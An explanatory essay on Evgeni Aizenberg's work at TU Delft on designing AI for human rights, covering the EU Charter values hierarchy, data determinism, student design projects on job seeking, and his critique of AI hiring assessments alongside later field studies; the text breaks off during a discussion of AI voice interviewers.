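# Evgeni Aizenberg on designing AI for human rights and meaningful human control

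## Who Evgeni Aizenberg is and where his work starts

Evgeni Aizenberg is an engineer who moved from medical imaging to studying how to design AI systems around human rights. He did most of this work as a postdoctoral researcher at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands, with Jeroen van den Hoven, a philosopher of technology at the same university. The two co-authored three papers. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) sets out a design process that begins with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. *Examining the assumptions of AI hiring assessments* (Aizenberg, Dennis and van den Hoven, 2023) argues that software that scores job applicants deprives them of a say in how employers see them. *Meaningful human control* (Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and twelve co-authors, 2023) proposes four properties that an AI system needs if people are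 to control it and be responsible for what it does.

### From MRI scans to AiTech

Aizenberg's early publications are on technical subjects, not ethics. The first entries on *Evgeni Aizenberg*, his page in the online computer science bibliography dblp, are a 2012 paper on recognising rotated images and a 2014 paper on a learning algorithm for a type of neural network. He then moved into medical imaging and received his doctorate from Leiden University on 14 March 2019. In *Computer-aided techniques for assessment of MRI-detected inflammation*, Aizenberg (2019) developed software to help doctors see and measure the inflammation that accompanies arthritis.

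*Automatic quantification of bone marrow edema on MRI of the wrist*, one study from this line of work, used wrist scans from 485 patients with early arthritis. Its software combined scans from two directions into a single three-dimensional image, outlined the small bones of the wrist by comparing the image with an anatomical atlas, and then estimated from the image's brightness how much of each bone showed edema, a build-up of fluid.

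Dutch doctoral candidates defend a list of short propositions along with the thesis, and Aizenberg used some of his to state the limits of such numbers. The automatic measurements largely agreed with the scores that readers give by eye, but he warned against viewing them as a replication of visual scoring. Blood vessels near a tendon could lead the software to overestimate the inflammation around it. He wanted doctors to use inflammation on MRI to complement other biomarkers, not replace them. By the time he criticized hiring software, Aizenberg had built automatic scoring systems himself and had had to explain their errors in public, though it would be a stretch to read that later criticism into his remarks about wrists and tendons.

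Aizenberg turned to ethics quickly, and the human rights paper appeared in 2020, the year after his doctorate. By then he had joined AiTech, TU Delft's interdisciplinary programme on meaningful human control over AI. A system is under meaningful human control when it responds to the relevant human moral reasons and people properly bear responsibility for what it does. In an undated profile on the university's website, Aizenberg describes himself as a postdoctoral researcher at AiTech and the leader of its project "Designing for Human Rights in AI". TU Delft also lists a practical part of the project, on helping job seekers represent themselves effectively. He also wrote for the general public in a blog called Data Crow Watch, and the TU Delft New Media Centre made a short animated film from the hiring study and presents it in *AI in Hiring*.

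Aizenberg and colleagues published the hiring paper on 21 October 2023. It lists his two Delft affiliations but gives his present address as the Human Centered Design Group at the University of Twente, another Dutch technical university. His co-author Matthew Dennis worked in the philosophy and ethics group at Eindhoven University of Technology.

In 2020 Aizenberg belonged to Delft's Department of Intelligent Systems and van den Hoven to its Department of Values, Technology and Innovation, but they had AiTech in common. Much of the philosophy in their joint papers predates the collaboration. The 2020 paper takes its central term, Design for Values, from a 2015 work on which van den Hoven was the lead author. In 2008 he and Noëmi Manders-Huits wrote about "statistical dehumanization" and about what an outside observer misses by never asking how a person sees their own life. Both themes return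 in the papers with Aizenberg. The paper on human control is less theirs than the other two, because it has thirteen authors and Siebert is the lead.

### What engineers and ethicists leave out

Companies and governments use algorithms to help decide whom to hire, whom to lend to, what to charge for insurance and where to send the police. Aizenberg and van den Hoven grant that this can make decisions more efficient and better grounded in evidence. But they worry that algorithms can also produce unjustified or discriminatory decisions, which people assume are accurate because a machine calculated them. Many engineers and ethicists had seen this problem by 2020, but Aizenberg and van den Hoven argue in the paper that neither group was trying to fix it in a way that could work.

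Engineers tend to treat discrimination as a defect of the model and look for a fix in the input data, the model itself or the decisions it produces. Any specification has to leave out most of the world, but this approach leaves out the people affected by the decisions and the institution that acts on those decisions. Andrew Selbst and colleagues had described the danger in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), and Aizenberg and van den Hoven use their name for it, the formalism trap. Designers fall into it when they assume that a mathematical definition captures the full meaning of a social concept such as fairness. Fairness is partly a matter of procedure and partly dependent on the setting, and all of it is open to dispute.

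Suppose a bank's engineers define a fair credit model as one that approves men and women at the same rate, and tune the model until it does. The bank then refuses a woman whose record shows a year without income. She spent that year nursing her father, but she has no one at the bank to explain this to. The model is fair by the engineers' definition, but many people would still say the bank treated her unfairly because she had no chance to be heard. Adjusting the approval rates would not meet that objection.

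Measuring approval rates is still useful, but it is a mistake to stop there. A bank that never compares the rates for men and women may not find out that it turns women away more often, and a single applicant has no way to tell.

According to Aizenberg and van den Hoven, ethicists fail in the opposite direction. Ethicists insist on transparency, explainability and fairness but often have little to offer on how to proceed. If the bank's engineers are told only to provide "transparency", they still don't know whether to publish the model, give each refused applicant the reasons, or just tell applicants that a model took part in the decision. These options require different systems, cost different amounts and would help different people.

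Aizenberg and van den Hoven rely on Selbst and colleagues for their charge against engineers, but they cite no one in particular for their charge against ethicists. Their own references also soften the diagnosis somewhat. They name half a dozen works from 2016 to 2019 that had also wanted to bring the values of stakeholders or of society into the design of AI, and they present their process as a workable version of what two European ethics bodies had asked for. Since others had also seen the gap, it is safer to read the paper as an attempt to supply a method that others had called for than as the discovery that one was missing.

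A good method must also avoid assuming that the answer has to be some form of AI. The writer Evgeny Morozov criticized this assumption, which he called solutionism, in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), and Selbst and colleagues count it among their traps. For example, a city where people wait months for a decision on housing benefit might buy software that ranks the applications by urgency. If the delay comes from a shortage of caseworkers, the queue will be as long as before, however good the ranking is. TU Delft's news item on the 2020 paper, *AiTech paper "Designing for Human Rights in AI" published*, warns that more automation is not always what people want. This matters for the rest of Aizenberg's work because a design process that can't end in a decision not to build the system has settled the most important question before anybody has consulted the people concerned.

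### Design for Values and its methods

Aizenberg and van den Hoven adopt Design for Values, an umbrella term for methods that turn moral and social values into concrete design requirements for a particular context. The requirements need not be about software. In the bank's case, one might be that the model disregards gaps in employment, and another that a loan officer hears the applicant before a refusal becomes final. This approach is called "socio-technical" because it considers people, organisations and technology together. That matters for the woman who nursed her father, because the best remedy for her might be a telephone call.

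Value Sensitive Design, which Batya Friedman and others have developed since the 1990s, is the best known of these methods. It combines three kinds of investigation:

- Conceptual investigations identify the stakeholders and the values at issue, and spell out what those values mean in the case at hand. Stakeholders are everyone a system affects. The loan officer is a direct stakeholder, because she uses the system. An applicant who never touches it is an indirect one, though the applicant has far more to lose.
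- Empirical investigations find out what these people need, what they think of the technology and how they have experienced it.
- Technical investigations build and test designs that support the values which the other work has brought out.

The steps have no strict order, and designers are supposed to repeat them. Suppose the bank builds a prototype that tells refused applicants why they were refused, and a man learns from it that his wife has debts she had not told him about. Transparency for him has reduced her privacy. Nobody had written that conflict down at the start, so the designers have to return to the conceptual work and decide what each value requires here.

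Researchers have many techniques for the empirical part. They can run surveys and interviews, watch people at work, give them cards to prompt discussion, or build rough prototypes with them. Aizenberg and van den Hoven single out value scenarios, which are imagined stories about the proposed technology and the people it would affect. A story set some years after launch can reveal misuses and slow social effects that an interviewee would not think of when asked their opinion of a new product.

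Participatory Design gives stakeholders a larger role, making them co-designers as well as sources of information. Aizenberg and van den Hoven draw two pieces of advice from its literature. The first is to explore alternative visions, which in practice means delaying the obvious technical solution long enough for marginalized people to propose something else. This is a direct precaution against solutionism. The second is to notice silences. If loan applicants stop talking once the bank's managers begin, for example, the designers should not assume that the applicants agree, but step back and ask whether everyone still has a voice.

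Interviews reveal what people value, but people can value things that harm others, or fail to complain about treatment they have got used to. Aizenberg and van den Hoven fix four basic values from the EU Charter in advance (dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity) rather than leaving the choice to interviews. They treat dignity as the foundation of the other three.

### Halbertal on dignity

Dignity is a hard word to build anything from. Almost everyone is in favour of it, and few could say what it requires of a credit model. Aizenberg and van den Hoven therefore come at it from the other side and ask what people experience as violations of their dignity. They take the answer from the philosopher Moshe Halbertal, who distinguished three kinds of violation in a recorded talk of 2015, *Three concepts of human dignity*:

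- *Humiliation*: putting people in a state of helplessness or insignificance, or taking away their autonomy over their own representation.
- *Instrumentalisation*: treating a person as exchangeable, and merely as a means to an end.
- *Rejection of one's gift*: making a person superfluous, by refusing to acknowledge what they contribute, hope for or could become.

Each has a counterpart in AI. A person who can do nothing about an opaque and biased decision against them suffers humiliation. Companies that collect vast amounts of data to sell advertising instrumentalise the people behind it, since one person's data is as useful to them as another's. Workers whose employer replaces them with a cheaper machine find that nobody wants what they have to give. They may also find that they were exchangeable all along, so the categories overlap and are more useful as a list of things to look for than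 as a way to sort cases.

As Aizenberg and van den Hoven report it, Halbertal's description of humiliation depends on the position a person ends up in, not on anyone's contempt. A decision made with a credit model can therefore humiliate someone, although a model cannot feel contempt. Even if humiliation needs somebody who humiliates, the organisation that chose to decide in this way is to blame.

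Aizenberg goes on to develop an idea from the entry on humiliation: the loss of autonomy over one's own representation. In the 2020 paper, this idea serves mainly to explain what is wrong with data determinism, the practice of judging people by what an algorithm predicts they might do or become rather than by what they have done and intend to do. For example, a court's software may rate a man as high risk because his demographic profile resembles that of people the police arrested in the past. Someone else has then decided who he is, for the purpose that matters most to him, without regard to his own account of himself.

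The 2020 paper has a name for what he has lost, autonomy over self-representation. The 2023 paper explicitly defines it as a person's ability to present their own identity, experience and aspirations, and to negotiate how others see them. Aizenberg and colleagues start from Halbertal, who spoke of people's autonomy to represent themselves to the world as they wish, and extend this idea in two steps. Philosophers usually discuss that kind of control in connection with privacy, where the harm is that others learn what a person wanted to keep back. Aizenberg and colleagues first consider the complementary case, in which others never take in something a person considers essential to show. They then add negotiation, because choosing what to display is not enough if people have no part in settling what others make of it. They borrow a phrase from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who wrote that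 we owe one another an "effort at identification", an attempt to see the world, including the label we are about to apply to someone, from that person's point of view.

Adding negotiation makes the idea easier to defend. A literal right to appear to the world as one wishes would protect swindlers as well as honest applicants, and nobody has ever had such a right, because other people form their own opinions. A right to negotiate is more limited. The bank may still refuse the woman with the missing year, provided that she could explain the gap and that someone tried to see it as she does. A better model would not resolve the complaint, because the bank's score might predict repayment very well and still leave her no part in shaping the picture of her that the bank acts on.

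## A design process that begins with human rights

Aizenberg and van den Hoven use a values hierarchy, a diagram they take from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, to turn values into specifications. A bank that wants to give applicants a say in how it sees them, for example, has to tell its engineers what to build. The hierarchy has values at the top. Below each value are norms, the properties or capabilities a technology needs to support that value. Below each norm are design requirements, which somebody can carry out and check.

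### From privacy to encryption

Their worked example is privacy. In a given setting, stakeholders may decide that privacy calls for informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure. Each norm then needs a requirement. Informed consent becomes a positive opt-in, where the system leaves a person's data alone until that person explicitly agrees. Confidentiality becomes homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data while they stay encrypted. The designers can make these requirements more specific, because an opt-in rule doesn't settle what the form says or what happens to somebody who declines.

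Each step in this chain is a judgment rather than a deduction. Emergency staff can't ask an unconscious patient for informed consent, so privacy there may have to mean that only the treating staff can open the file. Even at the bank, an applicant might accept the norm of consent but object that people tick boxes without reading them. Aizenberg and van den Hoven see this room for disagreement as an advantage, because a critic can point to the exact step they reject and propose another.

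For that to work, each link needs a stated reason. A lower item exists "for the sake of" a higher one, and van de Poel distinguished four things this can mean. In the bank's case they might look like this:

- The lower item is a means to the higher one. Encrypting the records is a means to confidentiality.
- The lower item is a goal, and achieving it contributes to the higher one. The bank might aim to halve the number of employees who can open an applicant's file.
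- The lower item enables the higher one without directly contributing to it. A notice in plain language enables informed consent, but the applicant still has to give it.
- The lower item removes an obstacle. If applicants lose the loan by refusing to share their browsing history, dropping that rule removes an obstacle to genuine consent.

Writing the reasons down makes them easier to challenge, but they may still be false. If nobody reads the notice, it doesn't enable applicants to do anything, and only empirical work with them would show whether they read it.

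### The tree of values from the EU Charter

Stakeholders work out the norms and requirements, but Aizenberg and van den Hoven took the values at the top from the EU Charter. Dignity is the root, because the Charter's official explanations call it "the real basis of fundamental rights". On the level below, they place freedom, equality, solidarity and the right to life. The first three each have their own title in the Charter. The Charter lists the right to life under dignity, but they set it beside the other three because it bears so directly on safety. The third level holds terms more familiar from AI ethics.

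| Value that serves dignity | Charter articles they highlight | Third-level values that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 6 (liberty and security), 8 (personal data), 11 (expression and information) | Privacy, transparency |
| Equality | 21 (non-discrimination) | Non-discrimination, privacy |
| Solidarity | 34 (social security and assistance) | Transparency |
| Right to life | 2 (right to life) | Safety |

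Privacy supports equality because a decision-maker who never sees a personal detail can't favour anyone for it. Transparency supports solidarity, which in the Charter concerns people who have lost a job, fallen ill or grown old. Software that compares these people with a sample treats their circumstances as a position in a distribution. If they can see the reasons for a decision and contest it, they can present their individual circumstances.

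As another example of solidarity, Aizenberg and van den Hoven imagine public transport companies that could quickly replace their whole fleet with self-driving vehicles. Replacing the fleet more slowly would give drivers time to retrain, so the requirement in this case is a timetable for the replacement.

Unfortunately, the tree includes nothing from the Charter's titles on citizens' rights and justice. Article 41 gives people the right to be heard before an EU institution takes a measure against them, and to know its reasons. Article 47 gives them the right to an effective remedy. The woman whom the bank refused over a missing year wants much the same from the bank. The paper does cover transparency and contestation under freedom and solidarity, and the authors describe their third level as open to expansion, so the omission would be easy to repair.

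Aizenberg and van den Hoven deliberately chose a European text, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which they regard as the most widely shared set of values among the EU's member states. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights covers more people, but societies interpret human rights differently, and an analysis meant for all of them would probably have to be even more abstract. Aizenberg and van den Hoven admit that their choice biases their work and that other cultures may well start from other values.

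They also treat human rights as moral and social values, not as law. A bank that designs only for compliance can stop once it meets its legal obligations, but applicants may ask for things that no statute requires, such as a phone call before a refusal. Designing for values can therefore go beyond the law. It could also fall short of the law if the participants agree on something unlawful, so legal requirements must remain the minimum.

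### Data determinism

Aizenberg and van den Hoven mainly criticize predictive software for data determinism, the habit of judging people by predictions about them. The problem begins with the choice of a target variable, the quantity the software is meant to predict. Suppose an employer wants software to identify good employees. People disagree about what makes a good employee, and the answer varies by job, but the software needs a single measure, so the employer picks last year's manager ratings. The software then searches for whatever correlates with high ratings, whether or not it causes good work.

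If staff can't contest their scores, they have to adapt to them. A call-centre worker who is good at calming angry customers may start cutting calls short because short calls tend to get high ratings. Aizenberg and van den Hoven consider this a loss of freedom because people can no longer act according to their own personality and wishes. People may also lose freedom without knowing that software is profiling them.

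Their remedy is to tell people about the profiling, give them reasons they can understand, and leave room for discretion in individual cases. The burden of proof falls first on the organisation that operates the algorithm. The people who would contest a decision should determine what counts as an understandable reason.

Taken literally, the definition of data determinism would make too many predictions objectionable. A lender has to guess whether someone will repay, since neither a clean record nor a sincere intention guarantees it. Human loan officers guess too, sometimes on worse evidence. The criticism is more convincing when organisations treat the prediction as final. The same credit score does less harm if the applicant can find out about it, respond to it and change the outcome, as the remedy also requires.

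### What a student adviser does

Software can also reach the right answer and still remove something of value from an activity. To identify such losses, Aizenberg and van den Hoven borrow a method from the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio and colleagues, who distinguish an activity's goal from its value as a practice.

Suppose a university wants software to write each student's curriculum plan, a job that academic counsellors have done until now. Software might well achieve the goal of a plan that fits the student's specialisation, past courses and grades. But a counsellor may also draw out interests the student would not have pursued alone, and offer support in anxious moments. Aizenberg and van den Hoven see a university as a community of learning that depends on trust and open communication, so they count these conversations as part of its purpose. A design that respects both the goal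 and the conversations might have software check prerequisites and timetable clashes while the counsellor talks with the student.

This describes advising at its best. At a university with one counsellor for a thousand students, advising may amount to ten minutes with a stranger, so designers should watch some real sessions before they decide what is worth protecting. They also need a staffing requirement, because otherwise the university may use the time the software saves to employ fewer counsellors.

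### When to leave AI out, and who is responsible

Sometimes no proposed design meets the norms. That can push designers to invent a better one, but Aizenberg and van den Hoven insist that stakeholders may also conclude that AI would do harm in that setting. The hierarchy lets stakeholders trace the failure from the requirement that nobody can meet up to the norm, value and right that would suffer. Aizenberg and van den Hoven argue that rejecting a system on these grounds would be no stranger than refusing to certify an unsafe car or bridge. The comparison is a little generous to their method, because a bridge inspector knows what load the bridge must carry, while they ask only that a design "sufficiently" fulfil the norms and don't say how much is enough.

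The company or public body that introduces the system is primarily responsible for the process. The state and democratic institutions should oversee and verify the work, settle disputes that stakeholders can't resolve, and keep the process open to public scrutiny. This division follows the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), under which businesses have a responsibility to avoid harming human rights and should consult the people affected. Aizenberg and van den Hoven see their process as complementing the impact assessments that such principles encourage. An assessment mainly identifies what a system must not do, while the design process also covers what people want from it.

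The weak point is that the organisation responsible for the process usually wants the system. It also pays for the consultation, so oversight is very important. Aizenberg and van den Hoven ask whether an outside body should certify the process but leave the question open.

### Three master's projects on looking for work

Between 2020 and 2022, three TU Delft students applied parts of this thinking to job search. All three worked with Quincy Dalh, a client who was developing services for job seekers, and concentrated on autonomy over self-representation, so they tried out only one branch of the tree.

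Aizenberg advised the earliest project, ter Haar Romenij's *Empowering Academic Graduate Job Search* (2020), which was finished some months before the journal published the 2020 paper. Ter Haar Romenij noted that nobody had yet used the roadmap. He designed a platform for Dalh's start-up, HelloCareer, that matches graduates with vacancies by the tasks they would do rather than by degree or job title. How the platform describes graduates determines which vacancies they see, so their self-representation is at stake before any employer sees them.

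He ran a survey, developed a vocabulary of tasks with graduates of three design programmes, tried prototypes with employers and tested the interface with users. Graduates had trouble describing their skills convincingly, and employers had trouble describing what their jobs required. The project ended with an interface design, and he used a values hierarchy to connect the design's requirements to self-representation.

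TU Delft's *Empowering job seekers with effective self-representation* presents the project as a practical example of the approach, but the project departed from that approach in one respect. Aizenberg and van den Hoven ask designers to postpone the obvious technical solution. Ter Haar Romenij began with the client's idea for a platform and, following a method for start-ups, tested the assumptions behind it. He did check that the problem was real. But because the project began with the platform, it was unlikely to end by recommending a bigger careers office, even though his own literature review cites research in which graduates who found work through their university were seven to eight percentage points less likely to end up in an unsuitable job.

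The next project examined video interviews in which applicants record their answers for software to analyse. In *The Meaning in Hiring*, van der Ploeg (2021) thanks Aizenberg as part of the supervisory team, although Aizenberg was not on the graduation committee. Van der Ploeg first interviewed two human resources professionals and two recent job seekers. None of them had encountered AI in a hiring process, so he staged an AI interview. Seven students and recent graduates recorded answers for what looked like an AI interviewer, while van der Ploeg played the part of the software.

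Van der Ploeg made the experience bad on purpose. In one part of the interview, people had 20 seconds, later 60, for questions that needed much longer. In another, they were repeatedly told, falsely, that their answer had not been received. The next day each participant got a report with garbled quotations and an unexplained percentage score. Participants missed being able to ask questions, steer the interview and tell how their answers were coming across, as they could in a conversation. Five of the seven said that it was hard to convey their meaning and values. One woman partly recognised herself in her report, although van der Ploeg had written it to be nonsense. People can convince themselves that a false description fits them, which is a risk for any design that relies on applicants to correct the software.

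Van der Ploeg then built a fairer version, in which applicants see how the system has transcribed and interpreted their answers and can correct any mistakes before being scored. Three design students tried it, two of whom had taken part before. They valued the chance to make corrections but felt the text lost much of what they had expressed in speech, and they wanted feedback during the interview, not afterwards. They also saw some advantages over an ordinary interview, such as being able to re-record an answer.

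He ended with three requirements: build feedback into the interview, make clear to applicants and employers what to expect from the software, and give people a way to reach a human when something goes wrong. Giving feedback during an interview requires software that can hold a conversation, which was hard to build in 2021. Language models can now do this, so the obstacle is more likely to be what employers want from the interview.

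We can learn little about commercial products from his participants' frustration, since he had set out to frustrate them. His more interesting conclusion was that, for anyone who wants to rule out all harm to self-representation, "it is best to currently not use AI systems in hiring". He carried on designing because, as he fairly pointed out, nobody has ever had perfect control over how others see them, and because he thought employers gain too much from these systems to give them up. But the option of rejecting AI has to remain open even when there is commercial demand for it. If demand decides whether a system gets built, it makes little difference that the designers can trace which right would suffer.

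Aizenberg was a mentor on the graduation committee for the last project, *Enabling job seekers' self-representation in job application* (Ahn, 2022). Ahn interviewed six job seekers with master's degrees, held a creative session with design students and designed an interactive online CV. Applicants arrange it around aspects of themselves, such as a skill or an interest, and connect each to their past experience and the job. Recruiters can click for more detail and leave questions, which the applicant can answer before an interview.

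Ahn showed the idea to four recent applicants. They liked having everything in one overview but did not want to spend much extra time on it. The sessions also brought out a conflict between values, since more freedom to represent oneself could mean less equality. Good storytellers would stand out whatever their experience, while other people find it hard to fill an open page.

Ahn had also planned to interview recruiters, hiring agencies and developers of AI tools, but dropped those interviews to concentrate on job seekers in the time available. The design therefore relies on the hope that recruiters, who may spend only seconds on a CV, will click through a longer one and write comments.

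### Who takes part, and who settles disagreements

Aizenberg and van den Hoven acknowledge that they have not settled who picks the stakeholders, how to assess whether those people agree, or when the designers have repeated the steps often enough. They expected case studies to provide some answers, which could then be developed into protocols for particular sectors. In the master's projects, students often chose participants who were easy to reach. Van der Ploeg found his interviewees through his own network, and nearly all of his prototype participants were young designers. He suspected that people have the least room to represent themselves when they apply for high-volume jobs, where an employer can easily replace one applicant with another, but he did not interview any applicants for such jobs.

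Alan Borning and Michael Muller (2012) had already raised related concerns about Value Sensitive Design. As van der Ploeg reports, they wanted more scrutiny of universal values and lists of values, a stronger voice for participants, and more openness about the researcher's own voice. The Charter tree is a list of values that participants did not write. But the EU's member states agreed on the Charter, which makes it less arbitrary than a single researcher's list, and participants still decide what the values require in their case. There is also good reason not to let them change the top of the tree, because a majority of stakeholders should not be able to vote away the equality of a minority.

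Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues (2009) argued that designers should begin with empirical work, so that they don't limit themselves in advance to the values in an established framework. Van der Ploeg's results support this argument. The job seekers he interviewed felt that they had represented themselves well in ordinary interviews, and the complaints came only after he had given people an interview meant to provoke them. He could fairly reply that people can't report what they lose in an AI interview until they have had one. Still, an experiment designed to threaten one value cannot show whether applicants care about it more than, say, a quick decision or an unbiased one.

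Another criticism is that an AI system that keeps learning after launch may come to affect values that nobody considered during the design. Partly for this reason, van der Ploeg added a second method based on repeated prototypes. Aizenberg and van den Hoven's process could also continue after launch, but somebody would then have to fund it indefinitely and have the power to withdraw the system.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven acknowledge that human rights are a disputed starting point, citing Stephen Hopgood's *The Endtimes of Human Rights* (2013), but they do not address his arguments. For a designer, the more pressing difficulty is that rights conflict. Freedom of expression can clash with protection from hate speech, and in the case of Ahn's CV, self-representation conflicts with equality. The tree helps people see which values are in tension, but it does not rank the values below dignity.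 Aizenberg and van den Hoven want the state and democratic institutions to settle the remaining disputes. That is reasonable, but courts and regulators decide by law, so the hardest cases still depend on the legal interpretation that the designers set aside at the start.

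## AI hiring assessments and the job seeker's own story

An AI hiring assessment scores job seekers' attributes from recorded answers, games or other measured behaviour. Vendors offer scores for qualities such as generosity, decision making and willingness to learn, and promise employers less tedious work and less prejudice. By 2023 critics had focused on discrimination, and some psychologists also doubted that the scores were reliable. Aizenberg and colleagues doubted that an employer can measure how well somebody works in a team, a problem that would remain even if a vendor made its scores reliable and free of discrimination.

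### Four assumptions behind a score

The software presents a stimulus, such as an interview question or a game, and measures how the applicant responds. Traditional personality tests do the same, so Aizenberg and colleagues place both in the psychometric paradigm, which treats an attribute as a stable quantity with one true score, measured with some error. In symbols, X = T + E: the observed score is the true score plus error, and the true score is the average a person would get over all acceptable test conditions. This involves four assumptions:

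- The attribute is stable across time and settings.
- It has a single true value.
- Differences between one measurement and the next are error.
- A number can meaningfully represent it.

These assumptions are reasonable for lifting a weight. If a warehouse applicant lifts 30 kilograms on Monday and just fails on Tuesday, she probably has fairly steady strength and had a bad day. Teamwork is different. A programmer might argue over every decision in a team of three, mostly listen in a team of twenty, and be a good colleague in both. Averaging the two would describe someone who is mildly argumentative everywhere, and would leave out how the programmer's behavior varies between teams, which is what an employer most needs to know.

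Whether arguing counts as good teamwork also depends on the programmer's colleagues. Aizenberg and his co-authors therefore call the meaning of such attributes context-dependent and socially constructed, and conclude that the employer and the applicant have to negotiate it. They need to discuss what the programmer did, why she did it and what this job would require of her. An employer who relies on a test score instead defines teamwork as whatever the test measures.

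A psychometrician could reply that a test doesn't have to average teamwork over every setting. Researchers could score it separately in small and large teams, and study the differences instead of treating them as error. A crude score can also help predict who will do well, even if it doesn't capture what teamwork means to anyone. Aizenberg and colleagues make a good conceptual case that a teamwork score is incomplete, but how much an employer loses by using one is an empirical question, and they collected no data on prediction.

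### Paul and Michelle

They illustrate the loss with two versions of a job interview. In the face-to-face version, Michelle, the employer, asks Paul for his view of healthy and productive teamwork. He tells her about a few tense months in the pandemic when several teammates fell ill and the others covered for them while struggling with the workload. Michelle may misunderstand him, but Paul can notice this and explain what the experience meant to him.

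In the other version, Paul records the same story for an algorithm. It analyses his facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice, and computes scores for teamwork, willingness to learn and conscientiousness. Paul can't tell how the software is interpreting him. Michelle sees his scores next to those of other candidates. She will hear the story only if she opens the recording, which she is unlikely to do unless he ranks near the top.

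Michelle has lost information relevant to the job, which is a validity problem. Aizenberg and colleagues also see a loss of dignity, because Paul has lost his autonomy over how he represents himself, and a more accurate score would not restore it.

The TU Delft New Media Centre spent eight months making a four-minute film of this argument. On its page about the film, the centre warns that AI-driven hiring "risks erasing the humanity behind every résumé". This goes further than the study, which allows for measuring attributes that are comparable to the ability to lift a weight.

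The story of Paul and Michelle also presents human interviewers favorably. Michelle is attentive and has time, while a real interviewer may be tired or may have judged the candidate on first sight. Aizenberg and colleagues acknowledge that people make unfounded assumptions about each other too, and want employers to support the conversation with training, policy and suitable procedures.

### What to ask before choosing an assessment

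They propose that employers consider four questions before deciding to use an algorithm:

- Which meanings of an attribute can this kind of assessment discover, and which does it miss?
- What other kinds of assessment are there?
- What are the ethical implications of choosing one over another?
- Which practical means of assessment fit the preferred kind?

To answer them, job seekers, managers, recruiters and designers first have to use concrete examples to work out what the attribute means in the particular job. They may discover that a manager who asks for "teamwork" wants people to cover each other's shifts, while the recruiter has been looking for cheerfulness. If the attribute fits the psychometric assumptions, the employer can consider a test. If not, the assessment should include some interaction between applicant and employer, which technology could support instead of replacing.

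Aizenberg and colleagues concede that this would probably take employers more effort, time and money, especially when there are many applicants. They expect some limits on self-representation and ask for a strong justification for each. Yet they also conclude that using assessments that impose a reductive, non-negotiable view of context-dependent attributes is "scientifically and morally" unacceptable. It is hard to hold both positions. If a limit is acceptable when there is a strong justification for it, then the extra effort and expense of avoiding scores might sometimes justify using them. An employer with 5,000 applicants for ten posts will not hold 5,000 conversations. If it gives up scored interviews, it may filter CVs instead, which would leave Paul even less room to explain himself.

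### Would a human scorer do better?

Aizenberg and colleagues accept that the argument counts equally against a personality questionnaire that a psychologist marks by hand. It also counts against a recruiter who watches a recording and fills in a form. A field experiment has since compared such recruiters with software.

For *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and received 3,296 applications. Four professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool each scored about a thousand recorded interviews from 0 to 5 on disputed qualities such as adaptability, composure and communication. The recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, while the AI used only transcripts.

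About a year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn. An AI score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7.2 percentage point higher chance of having a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. The AI also put more women in its highest-scoring tenth, where men made up 42% of applicants, compared with 63% in the recruiters' top tenth. The recruiters' scores for the first answer correlated above 0.8 with their scores for later ones, compared with around 0.5 for the AI, which suggests that the recruiters formed an impression early.

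This is some evidence that a score for composure can contain useful information, and that a human using the same form won't necessarily do better. But the AI scores explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job or role, and finding a job doesn't show that someone does it well. Neither scorer could ask the applicant questions, so the experiment didn't test the kind of interview Paul had with Michelle.

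Free conversation has problems too. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, cite a long line of personnel research in which structured interviews predicted performance better than unstructured ones. Unstructured judgment also leaves more room for prejudice. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States. Some no longer trusted polished applications and had gone back to "vibe checks" and their own sense of who fits the company culture. An applicant from an unfamiliar background could easily do worse in a vibe check than in a scored assessment.

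Negotiation is possible in a structured interview. Michelle can ask every applicant the same questions, which would protect them from her whims, and still let Paul correct her when she misreads his answer.

### How applicants respond to AI

People present themselves differently when they expect AI to judge them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants. Those who expected AI to assess them emphasised their analytical side and played down their intuition, because they believed that AI values analysis.

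In one experiment, participants rated on a seven-point scale how analytically they approach tasks. The average was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI. In an exploratory calculation with a pass mark of 6, chosen by the researchers, 27% of participants would have been selected only under AI assessment. Other pass marks gave similar results.

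Most of these participants came from an online research panel, and many only imagined applying. But the effect also appeared when participants competed for a real place in a research pool. It shrank but did not disappear when they learned that a human would make the final decision. When Goergen and colleagues asked participants to consider that the algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected, the participants presented themselves much as they would to a human.

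People already adjust to human assessors, and AI adds to that habit. But Paul can watch Michelle's reactions and ask what she is looking for, while someone recording answers for software has to guess. The finding is also a problem for the psychometric paradigm, because a score is less stable if it depends on who or what the applicant thinks will read it.

Many applicants drop out when asked to record interview answers, and the one-way format seems to put them off more than AI scoring does. Avery and colleagues found that 40% of applicants invited to record answers did so, compared with 68% of those invited to a live video call and 85% of those asked only to click a link to confirm their interest. Whether applicants expected an AI or a human to score the recording made no significant difference. In a separate survey experiment, people rated recorded interviews as less fair than live ones and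 assumed they faced more competition.

### When the software can hold a conversation

Aizenberg and colleagues wrote that the algorithm in Paul's interview could not capture the richness and context of his experience. Software need not have that limitation anymore. A language model can ask Paul who covered for whom and what he learned from it, then write Michelle a page about him instead of giving her a number. The remaining objection concerns what happens to the story afterwards, and the field studies differ on this.

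In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The agent said at the start that it was an AI, and followed the same interview guide as the human recruiters. A human recruiter reviewed each interview and made the decision.

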